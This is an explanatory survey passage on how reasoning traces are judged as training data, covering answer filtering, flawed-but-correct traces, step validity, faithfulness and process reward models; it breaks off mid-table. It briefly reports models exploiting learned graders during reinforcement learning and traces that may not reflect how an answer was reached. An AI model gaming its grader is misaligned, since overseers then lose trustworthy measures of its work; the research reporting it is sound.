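# Judging the quality of machine-written reasoning used as training data

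## Reasoning traces as training data and the meanings of quality

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. On a mathematics problem, it may contain a restatement of the question, some calculation, a false start, a check and a result. Developers first wanted such text because models that write out intermediate steps tend to solve more multi-step problems. They now also use it as training data. A teacher model writes traces and a student model learns to produce similar text, a process usually called distillation. The teacher is normally the stronger model, though a model can also learn from its own traces.

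Choosing which traces are worth learning from is hard because there are so many. The training set in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) holds 536,258 examples, or about 906 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) for the student to predict. Nobody reads a collection of that size, so a rule or another model chooses the traces, and both depend on some idea of what makes a trace good.

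### From a teacher's output to a training set

The basic procedure is to sample traces from a teacher, filter them, and fine-tune a student on the traces that pass. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a large-scale example. The developers sampled several responses to each problem from a partly trained version of the model and kept only the correct ones. They also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. When no simple rule could check an answer, they had another of their models compare the response with a reference answer. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and the mathematical ones averaged about 6,000 tokens.

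The main tool for selecting traces is the answer filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the known answer or, for code, passes the tests. Some projects also have the traces read. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes tuning an open model for the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The model wrote its own traces and solved 959 of 1,076 training inputs. An AI agent later read 1,144 traces from this round and the next in full and removed 16: seven for contradictions, five for drifting off the task, three for dithering and one for asserting a rule without justification. So few removals could mean either that the traces were clean or that the agent was lenient. The project had first tried training on answers without reasoning, and the resulting model scored about 2% on the benchmark's semi-private test set, close to the score of the untuned model with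 its reasoning switched off.

Practical limits also shape the data. Many frontier models do not show their full reasoning, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out, so fewer models can serve as teachers. Developers may also cut off traces that exceed the length limit in training, which is typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

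### A right answer by a wrong route

An answer filter checks only the final answer, so it can accept flawed reasoning, as a small counting problem shows. A pupil must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. How many choices are there?

English takes one place, which leaves three places and five courses to fill them, so there are 10 combinations. Only one of these, History with Art and Latin, has no mathematics, so the answer is 10 − 1 = 9. Counting by cases also gives 9, with 3 choices that have both mathematics courses, 3 with Algebra but not Geometry, and 3 with Geometry but not Algebra.

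Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, a study of whether traces with wrong answers can still teach, print a solution to this problem by Google's open model Gemma-2-27B-IT. In outline it runs:

1. English, Algebra and Geometry. Pick the fourth course from History, Art and Latin: 3 ways.
2. English, Algebra and another mathematics course. Pick one more from the remaining three: 3 ways.
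3. English, Geometry and another mathematics course. Pick one more from the remaining three: 3 ways.
4. Total: 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

The list has only two mathematics courses, so steps 2 and 3 describe the same choices as step 1. The trace counts those three choices three times and misses the six choices with only one mathematics course. It still reaches the correct answer, 9, because there happen to be as many ways to pick one course out of three as to pick two. If Music were added to the list, the correct answer would be 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, but the trace's method would give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

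This is a flawed-but-correct trace, one that reaches the right answer through at least one invalid step. Chandra and colleagues also print a second attempt by the same model. It correctly splits the problem into three cases (both mathematics courses, Algebra only, and Geometry only) but counts 6 ways to pick two courses from three instead of 3, and so gets 15. An answer filter keeps the first attempt and discards the second, though a mathematics teacher might well give the second more marks.

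### What the training rewards

Once a trace has passed the filter, supervised fine-tuning trains the student to predict it token by token. Let *x* be the problem and *y* the target text, which consists of the trace followed by the answer. For a target of *T* tokens the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

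Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to the target token $y_t$ after the problem $x$ and the earlier target tokens $y_{<t}$. Each term of the sum is one token's surprisal. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes θ to make the teacher's text less surprising to the student.

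The formula has no term for truth. The words "another math course" in step 2 enter the sum in the same way as the sound words of step 1, and the final 9 is one token among many. The size of the correction does vary from token to token. If the student gives a token probability *p*, the correction to that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so the student learns little from tokens it already rated likely and a good deal from those it rated unlikely. A false step therefore gets as large a correction as a true step that the student rated equally unlikely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys many schemes that weight tokens unequally and notes that it is hard to tell a difficult reasoning step from noise using weights based on probability or loss alone.

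Sources disagree about whether the student learns anything beyond the wording of the traces. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on training, that fine-tuning "teaches form". Yu and colleagues claim in their opening pages that training on long reasoning compels a model to internalise the causal structure of problems, but nothing in the loss compels that. A model may learn a general method if that is the easiest way to predict many traces, but only experiments can show when this happens.

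Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains the student on its own attempts instead of a teacher's text. The student writes a group of attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In GRPO, a common variant, the weight of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* shows algebraically that, with some simplifications, the part of the GRPO loss for right attempts is the fine-tuning loss above, with the student's own successes replacing the expert solution.

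The two methods differ in whose text the student learns from and in whether it learns from failures, but neither evaluates individual steps. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for a correct final answer and a prescribed format, and did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) argues that spreading one score over a whole attempt updates flawed steps as strongly as valid ones. The course-counting trace would earn full marks. But when the same habit gives 12 instead of 16 on the version with Music, reinforcement learning makes the habit less likely, whereas an answer filter only leaves that trace out of the training set.

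### What "quality" can mean

If neither method evaluates the steps, their quality has to be judged outside the training. The field's vocabulary makes this harder. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found the terms "highly unstandardized", with different papers using the same word for different properties. The table separates six properties and applies each to the trace that ends 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.

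| Property | What it asks | What a judge needs | Verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Does the final answer match the known answer? | The text and an answer key | Passes |
| Step validity | Is each step true, and does it follow from the problem and the steps it uses? | The text and the problem | Fails at steps 2 and 3 |
| Coherence | Does each step follow logically from the steps before it? | The text | Arguable |
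| Grounding | Does the trace agree with the facts given in the problem? | The text and the problem | Passes |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect how the model reached its answer? | Access to the model that wrote it | Unknown |
| Teaching value | How much does a student improve, on a stated measure, from training on it? | A training run | Unknown |

Step validity is the strictest property that a reader can judge from the text of a trace. Even the last line of this trace is invalid in a sense. The addition is right, but the sum gives the number of possible choices only if the three cases don't overlap and together cover every choice. These cases overlap and leave some choices out. The example is not unusual. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached a share of 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

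Whether a trace counts as coherent depends on how strictly the term is defined. Lee and Hockenmaier require only that earlier steps supply whatever a later step needs. A step that adds 42 fails this requirement if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. The course-counting trace does well by this standard, because its cases come in order and its last line adds the three numbers directly above it. A reader who asks for logical connection will object that step 2 repeats step 1 and that the total does not follow. Lee and Hockenmaier concede that judgements of coherence are subjective. *Local Coherence or Global Validity? (2025)* reports that reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems made traces more coherent, but warns that more coherent traces are not necessarily more correct.

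Grounding is easier. The trace uses the right six courses, puts English in every case and never omits the mathematics requirement. All its errors are in inference. In many older papers, "faithfulness" means grounding, often together with validity, which invites confusion with the newer sense of the word.

In the newer sense, faithfulness concerns the trace's relation to the model that wrote it. Gemma may have counted the way the trace describes, or it may have seen the problem before, recalled the 9 and produced three cases that add up to it. The trace would look the same either way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and adds that because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers rely on indirect measures whose conclusions vary between tasks and models. Part of faithfulness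 is whether the model used its trace to reach its answer, which "cannot be read off transcripts alone" (Jia, Benton and Easley, *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, 2026). Testing this requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. With the course problem, an experimenter might change the "3 ways" in step 2 to "4 ways" and see whether Gemma then answers 10.

A trace can therefore have either validity or faithfulness without the other, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate targets for evaluation. If Gemma really counted the same three choices three times, its trace is invalid but entirely faithful. If the model had instead recalled the answer and then written out a textbook solution, the trace would be valid but unfaithful.

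Teaching value is the property that a developer of student models ultimately pays for, and no amount of reading reveals it. Measuring it takes at least two training runs that differ only in their data. The result also belongs to a particular student and a particular test as much as to the traces. The OpenThoughts project, which builds open sets of reasoning data, chose one of its recipes through more than 1,000 controlled experiments, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Checking the answers helped a student with 32 billion parameters and hurt one with 7 billion. A single trace among hundreds of thousands usually has too small an effect to measure, so researchers compare whole sets. What would the course-counting trace teach? Perhaps the useful habit of splitting a problem into cases, perhaps the bad habit of counting one case three times, or perhaps only how to lay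 out a solution. (Lee and Hockenmaier's "utility" is something else again: whether a step helps to reach the right answer to the problem at hand.)

### The question in dispute

A stronger model can play three roles in this process. As an author, it writes the traces the student learns from. As a reference, it supplies a standard, such as a worked solution or its next-token probabilities, for judging text that may come from elsewhere. As a grader, it scores traces, either whole or step by step. One model may play all three roles in the same project, but skill in one doesn't guarantee skill in another. For example, Gemma could write the course-counting trace without noticing that its cases overlap.

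Researchers disagree about which of these properties predicts what a student learns. Developers who filter traces by their answers assume that answer correctness does, while those who check each step assume that validity does. Others doubt that any property of the trace alone is enough. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) compared synthetic traces from two teachers on the same student and concluded that quality depends on whether the style of reasoning suits the student, as well as on correctness.

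Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because, as Yu and colleagues warn, many published conclusions about reasoning data rest on correlations. A set of longer traces, for example, may also differ in structure, in the number of tokens the student is trained on, in the difficulty of the problems and in the teacher that wrote them, and any of these could explain why the student performs better. Experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed deserve the most weight, but they are difficult to do with text. Correcting steps 2 and 3 of the course-counting trace would also change its wording, and therefore the probability the student assigns to it.

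## The view that a correct final answer is enough

Many large data sets are filtered only by whether the final answer is correct, so nobody reads the steps, and there are good arguments for this approach.

### The case for checking only the answer

A short program can check a final answer using almost no compute. Anyone who repeats the check gets the same verdict, even across millions of traces.

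Judging the reasoning itself is slower and easier to get wrong than checking the final answer. A model in training can also learn to score higher with a model grader without reasoning any better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that models exploited learned graders during large-scale reinforcement learning, and gives this as a reason for rewarding reasoning by fixed rules alone. Training with those rules alone raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

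There is a statistical argument too, and its clearest form comes from critics of the view. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, let α be the probability that a model reasons validly and ε the probability that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the model is right with probability α + ε(1 − α). The share of valid traces among those that pass an answer filter is therefore

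$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose half of a teacher model's reasoning traces are valid, and one in twenty of the invalid traces reaches the correct answer by chance. Keeping only the traces with correct final answers then raises the share of valid traces from 50% to about 95%, without anyone checking the individual steps.

### From STaR to million-trace data sets

An influential early version of the recipe dates from 2022. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on its own reasoning:

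1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the traces whose answers match the key.
3. Fine-tune the original model on those traces.
4. Let the new model write the next round of traces, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

Zelikman and colleagues based the method on the assumption that "rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality" than the others. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 68.8% after training with the method and 60.0% after training to answer directly. The direct version learned from every training question, while the filter left only 69.7% of them for the other. On grade-school mathematics problems, the score rose from 5.8% to 10.1%.

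The loop leaves out any question that the model never answers correctly. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked it to reason towards that answer, and removed the hint before training. These traces raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger. However, a trace written towards a known answer may not show how a model could have found that answer.

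Later projects mostly sampled several attempts per problem from a stronger teacher and discarded the failures, a method called rejection sampling. DeepSeek added general material to its 600,000 reasoning examples, for a total of about 800,000. Reasoning made up roughly three quarters of the set, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on this data. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that these models did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

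Open projects copied the recipe within months. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, describes the typical data set as mathematics or coding problems, each with one or more validated traces from R1. The OpenThoughts project began the same way, with a set of 114,000 questions in which the mathematics, code and puzzle traces had passed a check but the science traces had not been checked. Its next release mixed 600,000 verified examples with 200,000 unverified ones, and its third, with 1.2 million examples, dropped answer filtering. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) likewise kept solutions that had failed checks among its 736,712 Python traces. Both teams had run experiments in which filtering brought no benefit.

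### What the filter lets through and what it loses

Ye and colleagues measured how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. They took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and had Anthropic's Claude judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the correct responses. It may have missed subtle errors and objected to steps that were merely terse, so the figure is no more precise than "about a quarter".

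In one of their examples, the problem is to find the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The trace starts by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. Genuine coins would put 3 grams against 8, so the scale tips whether or not a coin is false, and the result gives almost no information. (A sound start is to weigh the 2 and 3 gram coins against the 5 gram coin, because genuine coins would balance.) The trace includes conclusions drawn from the uninformative weighing, but its final answer, 2, is correct.

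Lucky answers are most common when problems are hard or have few possible answers. If only one trace in ten is valid and ε is still 0.05, the formula gives 31% of kept traces as flawed. If half the traces are valid but the question is yes-or-no, so a guess succeeds half the time, a third of the kept traces are flawed. The high share of flawed traces that Lee and Hockenmaier cite for olympiad-level problems fits this pattern.

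Taking more samples can let more flawed reasoning through on the hardest problems. Suppose a teacher cannot reason validly about a problem, but each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer by luck. Sixteen attempts then have a 56% chance of producing at least one trace that passes, and every such trace is flawed. Zelikman and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. They got more right answers from wrong reasoning, and worse models. In the arithmetic task, the written working became meaningless. They also warned that yes-or-no questions would yield many poor traces and called filtering them an open problem.

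A defender of this view can reply that nobody has a much better filter. Ye and colleagues scored the reasoning steps with a separately trained model and dropped the lower-scoring half of the responses with correct final answers. That removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, but dropping a random half would have removed about 50%.

The check also makes errors, because a program has to find the final answer in the text and recognise equivalent forms of it. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) refiltered their 114,000-question set with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, which left 83,000 examples. The student trained on these scored 82.2% on 500 mathematics problems when Math-Verify also marked the test, but 55.0%, about 27 points lower, when another standard program marked it.

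In programming, the weak point is the tests. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) started from a public set of about 34,000 contest problems and excluded those with unstable verdicts, for example because of ambiguous input formats or inconsistent tests. That left 26,641 for training and 1,000 for evaluation.

### Whether the filter earns its cost

None of this would matter much if student models trained on filtered traces did better. Guha and colleagues tested whether they do. They generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1 in each of three subjects, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. They trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. As a control, they discarded half the answers at random.

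| Training set | Examples | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Answers that agree with the majority | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

The standard errors are around half a point. Both checks did slightly better than the random selection of equal size on code, and slightly worse on mathematics and science. Guha and colleagues concluded that filtering was not worth the loss of data.

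That conclusion is sensible for their pipeline, but it is weaker evidence against the answer filter than it looks, because neither check used an answer key. The majority check compared R1's answers with one another, and the last row shows the result of having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge work by a much stronger reasoner. A further experiment on code has the same weakness, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the unit tests. A student trained on 16,000 examples that passed those tests scored slightly lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench than one trained on 16,000 random examples (36.0 against 38.5).

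The project used answer matching and unit tests to check the original 114,000-question set. This checking raised the larger student's average score from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered the smaller student's from 45.0 to 41.9. Guha and colleagues do not explain why the effects differed.

Some evidence favours filtering by final answer. *RARE* (2025) describes training student models on traces from a teacher model that could consult retrieved documents, with questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Letting the teacher try up to eight times for a correct answer, instead of once, improved 14 of 15 student scores and left the other unchanged. One student, Llama-3.1-8B, gained between 0 and 3.5 points. But the extra attempts produced more usable examples as well as more correct ones, so the gains may come partly from the larger amount of training data.

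Ahmad and colleagues ran the solutions from 445,618 R1 traces for contest problems against real test suites, and 151,251 passed. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 54.1 on LiveCodeBench after training on all the traces and 47.0 after training on only the passing ones. The full set is almost three times as large, which could explain the gap. But the student scored 52.3 when trained on a set of failing traces the same size as the passing set. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing traces came from harder problems, so the two equal-sized sets still differed in difficulty. Isolating the effect of correctness would require equal numbers of right and wrong traces for the same problems.

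*Hint Tuning* (2026) points to a similar cause. Fan, Li and colleagues wanted to stop a reasoning model from thinking at length about easy problems. They had it write traces for 1,000 problems and shortened each one to the part that a simpler model needed to find the answer. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%.

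Their explanation is that the filter mostly removes long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, which contain the habits a student needs for such problems. Trace lengths support the claim about what the filter removes, with a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct-only set. Guha and colleagues provide some support for the claim that students need these attempts. When they removed traces longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000, the student's average fell from 51.4 to 42.3, although this also made the set smaller.

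The experiment is weak evidence. The unfiltered set had more than twice as many examples, and Fan and colleagues report no random sample of 421 for comparison. Each test has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on one test and six on the other. The model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 before any of this training, well above both results, so the experiment compares two ways of losing accuracy in exchange for shorter answers. In the paper's main results, the full method scores 32.7% on HMMT 2025, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, with a model whose starting scores nearly match those in the filtering experiment. If it is the same model, the two scores for the full method differ by as much as the effect being tested.

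Still, the finding about difficulty makes sense regardless of the scores, because a teacher model fails more often on hard problems. Keeping only correct answers therefore makes the training set easier as well as more accurate. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, found that filtering by length and difficulty also lowered scores, attributed the drop to lost variety, and kept all 583,000 of its traces. A developer who wants to keep hard problems in a filtered set can sample them more often, but correct answers to those problems are the most likely to have been reached by luck.

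### Tasks without a checkable answer

Checking the final answer requires an answer key or a set of tests. A proof written in ordinary prose has no final number to compare, because the proof is itself the answer. The first OpenThoughts set contained such questions, and Guha and colleagues tried removing them because their numerical check could not handle them. Restricting the data in this way lowered the student's average from 41.9 to 39.4, with most of the loss in code.

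Some tasks have an answer key that is easy to match by chance. *RM-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reason about which of two chatbot replies is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning traces and chose the wrong reply in about 25% of them, mainly on harder chat tasks. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would pass a final-answer filter half the time. The project gave each failure, with the correct verdict, to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new trace ending in that verdict.

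An essay, a piece of advice or a research plan has no single correct answer to check against. Zelikman and colleagues suggested using the most common answer among many samples when there is no answer key, but this works only if answers are short enough to match one another. DeepSeek used learned graders for its general data, despite having rejected them for reasoning. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by another of its models. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training against them risked teaching the model to exploit the grader.

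## The view that every step must be valid and connected

Supporters of a stricter standard want a person or a model to judge the steps of a trace as well as its answer, because a student model learns the false steps along with the true ones. This check could catch traces that pass an answer filter by reaching the right answer through flawed steps, but it requires a definition of a good step and a way to score millions of steps.

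### Reasons to judge the steps

Step labels carry more information than a verdict on the final answer, because they show where a solution goes wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and adds that step labels directly reward a model for reasoning in a way that people endorse. Step labels also work without an answer key, since a labeller can judge a solution by looking for its first mistake.

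Filtering by answer can also discard good reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models. Of Gemma's traces, four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. The sample is tiny, but a judge that checks each step could in principle reject the four flawed traces and recover much of the reasoning in the six with minor problems.

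More accurate models do not necessarily reason more soundly. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a step grader to estimate the share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step. Across a range of open mathematics models, this share fell as accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 31.0% of the problems and a related one with 70 billion solved 18.7%, but the share was almost the same for both, at 16.7% and 16.5%.

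### What makes a step good

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into grounding (often called factuality), validity, coherence and usefulness. They use a wrong date to show how grounding differs from validity. A step that puts Einstein's death in 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955. The same step is invalid if the earlier steps give only his birth year, 1879, and his age at death, 76, because the error is then in the inference.

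Validity has a strict and a loose meaning. In mathematics, a valid step is a correct one. In work on commonsense questions, some researchers accept any step that does not contradict the earlier ones. Step 2 of the course-counting trace is valid only in the loose sense.

Shuffling a sound trace leaves every statement true but makes the trace incoherent, because some statements now come before the facts they depend on. But people disagree about how much a writer may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention that annotators of one dataset marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, while annotators of another did not.

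A grader can judge a step's usefulness by comparing it with a known solution or by estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Direct judgements of usefulness are unreliable. *PRO-Step*, a project on models that search for documents, had a frontier model audit its step labels.

*PRO-Step* (2026) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, but only 0.12 on whether reasoning steps add useful new information.

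Missing or redundant steps can spoil a trace even when each step looks valid. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these faults from errors inside a step. The course-counting trace repeats some choices and omits others, and the total is the only step where a grader can mark the omission.

A single grader may not be able to judge all four properties. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results and found that graders good at spotting invalid steps were usually good at spotting incoherent ones. Skill at judging grounding was a poor predictor of skill at judging validity.

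### Scores from similarity and contradiction

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offered an early set of automatic scores, most of which need no reference solution. A small model turns each step and each sentence of the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For step $h_i$ and question sentences $s_j$, the grounding of the step is

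$$\alpha_i = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, so a step scores well if it closely resembles some sentence in the question. The trace's grounding score is the average over all steps, which ROSCOE calls "faithfulness", in the older sense of the word. Another score falls when a step resembles an earlier one. A third is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps, as estimated by a classifier.

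The course-counting trace would probably do well on two of these, because its steps name courses from the question and no two steps contradict each other. Its repetition score would fall because steps 2 and 3 have nearly the same wording. But a correct solution would also lose marks for repetition, since it would contain two nearly identical sentences, one for Algebra without Geometry and one for Geometry without Algebra.

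Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores on solutions they had deliberately damaged and on solutions that experts had judged. The best score for each dataset had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 1.00 with the deliberate damage, but only 0.54 to 0.82 with the experts' judgements. The cut-offs also did not transfer between datasets. One that detected repetition in one dataset would have flagged almost every solution in another as faulty.

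Xia and colleagues found that two ROSCOE scores did little better than chance at separating flawed from sound reasoning in mathematics solutions with correct answers. Researchers still use the method. Ling and colleagues used it to score four recent models, whose grounding scores on school mathematics all fell between 0.81 and 0.83. The models may be equally well grounded, or the score may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them.

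### Process reward models

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues hired people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, then trained a model to predict the label at the end of each step. A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, which estimates the chance that every step is right.

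They tested the grader by having it pick the best of many attempts at each problem. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers. In a smaller experiment, they trained new graders on whole solutions labelled right or wrong, either with an answer key or by their large step grader. The step grader's labels produced a better grader, which they attribute to how the step grader treats solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Training on labels for individual steps worked better still.

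These results concern choosing answers, which is a different task from choosing training data. Most of the labelled solutions also reached wrong answers but had been rated highly by an earlier grader. A developer who has already filtered out wrong answers needs to catch errors in solutions that reach the right answer, which were less common in that data.

Xia and colleagues trained their own grader, ReasonEval, on the same labels. It gives each step *i* three probabilities: positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (incorrect). From these it computes

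$$\text{validity}_i = p_i^{\text{positive}} + p_i^{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \text{redundancy}_i = p_i^{\text{neutral}}$$

The whole trace gets the lowest validity score and the highest redundancy score of any of its steps. The table applies this rule to the course-counting trace, using invented probabilities for a grader that detects the double counting.

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
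|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both mathematics courses: 3 ways | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2. Algebra and "another" mathematics course: 3 ways | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3. Geometry and "another" mathematics course: 3 ways | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4. Total: 9 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The trace has a validity score of 0.40 and a redundancy score of 0.25. Xia and colleagues removed anything with validity below 0.5 or redundancy above 0.15 when they selected training data, so this trace would fail both tests. If the validity scores are treated as step probabilities, multiplying them, as Lightman and colleagues do, gives 0.14. Their average is 0.66, which would pass a cut-off of 0.5.

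The rule for combining scores matters even more for long traces. If a grader is 99% sure of each step in a 200-step trace, the product is 0.13, about the same as for the course-counting trace. An average has the opposite weakness, because one fatal error among 200 steps barely changes it. Ye and colleagues average the scores and separately penalise traces with too many steps or only one.

The source of the labels affects what a grader learns. Human labels are expensive, so many projects estimate a step's quality from how often a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer, as *LeanPRM* (2026) describes. *LeanPRM* itself uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Labels from continuations measure usefulness more than validity. In the course problem, a model continuing from step 2 could easily copy the pattern, add 3 + 3 + 3 and reach 9, so the false step would get a good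 label. Lee and Hockenmaier report that graders trained on such labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than graders trained on validity labels. Training on examples that scored well on both properties produced a strong grader.

### Grading without hindsight

When a grader reads a whole trace, later text can influence its view of earlier steps. A grader that sees the correct 9 at the end of the course-counting trace may excuse the steps that led there. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, propose causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE) to avoid this. For each step, the grader sees only the question and the earlier steps:

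$$\text{Eval}_a(\text{Step}_k \mid Q, \text{Step}_1, \ldots, \text{Step}_{k-1})$$

Here *a* is the property to judge, either relevance or coherence. A relevant step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. A coherent step follows logically from the earlier ones. To judge step 2 of the course-counting trace, the grader would have the list of courses and step 1, which are enough to see that there is no third mathematics course.

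Do and colleagues recruited six experts in mathematics teaching to label 200 model-written solutions. Half the solutions were to grade-school problems and half to harder ones, and about half the solutions in each set contained an error. Three experts labelled every step in each set. A solution counted as relevant or coherent only if all its steps did.

Among the flawed solutions to grade-school problems, 52% of those with only relevant and coherent steps reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. Do and colleagues take this as evidence that relevance and coherence contribute to success. But the comparison covers only about 50 solutions, and the severity of the errors may explain the difference, since a solution with one small slip is more likely both to stay coherent and to reach the right answer. The result also matters for selecting training data. Flawed solutions with relevant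 and coherent steps are the most likely to pass a filter that checks only the final answer, so catching them requires checking the validity of the steps as well.

Seven models then graded the steps, both with CaSE, which hides later steps, and with a common method that shows the grader the whole trace. On average, CaSE raised agreement with the experts on relevance and coherence by less than one percentage point on the grade-school set, to about 88% for each, and by about two points on the harder set, to 85% for relevance and 84% for coherence. Do and colleagues designed CaSE to judge those two properties, but it helped most with correctness, where agreement with existing human labels rose from 71% to 91% on the grade-school set and from 74% to 91% on the harder one. The high agreement figures overstate how well the models tell good steps from bad, since most steps are good and a lenient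 grader will usually be right. On a measure that gives good and bad steps equal weight, CaSE averaged only 0.67 to 0.70 out of 1 for relevance and coherence.

### Whether step scores choose better training data

Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval as a filter on 10,000 solutions that GPT-3.5 had written to competition problems. Removing solutions with low validity or high redundancy left 56.7% of the set. A student model, Mistral-7B, scored 22.0% after training on the filtered set and 20.0% after training on random sets of the same size. It scored 22.2% after training on the full set, so the filter reduced the amount of training data without improving the student. Xia and colleagues do not compare ReasonEval with a filter that checks only final answers, which might have produced some of the same benefit by removing wrong answers.

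Do and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing two training sets drawn from the same pool of traces by Google's Gemini. One was s1K, a well-known set of 1,000 examples selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. For the other, they used CaSE to choose 1,000 traces in which every step passed. They trained student models of three sizes on each set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, followed by the percentage of solutions that CaSE judged coherent and relevant throughout.

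| Student | Training set | Correct | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | s1K | 16.67 | 30.00 | 36.67 |
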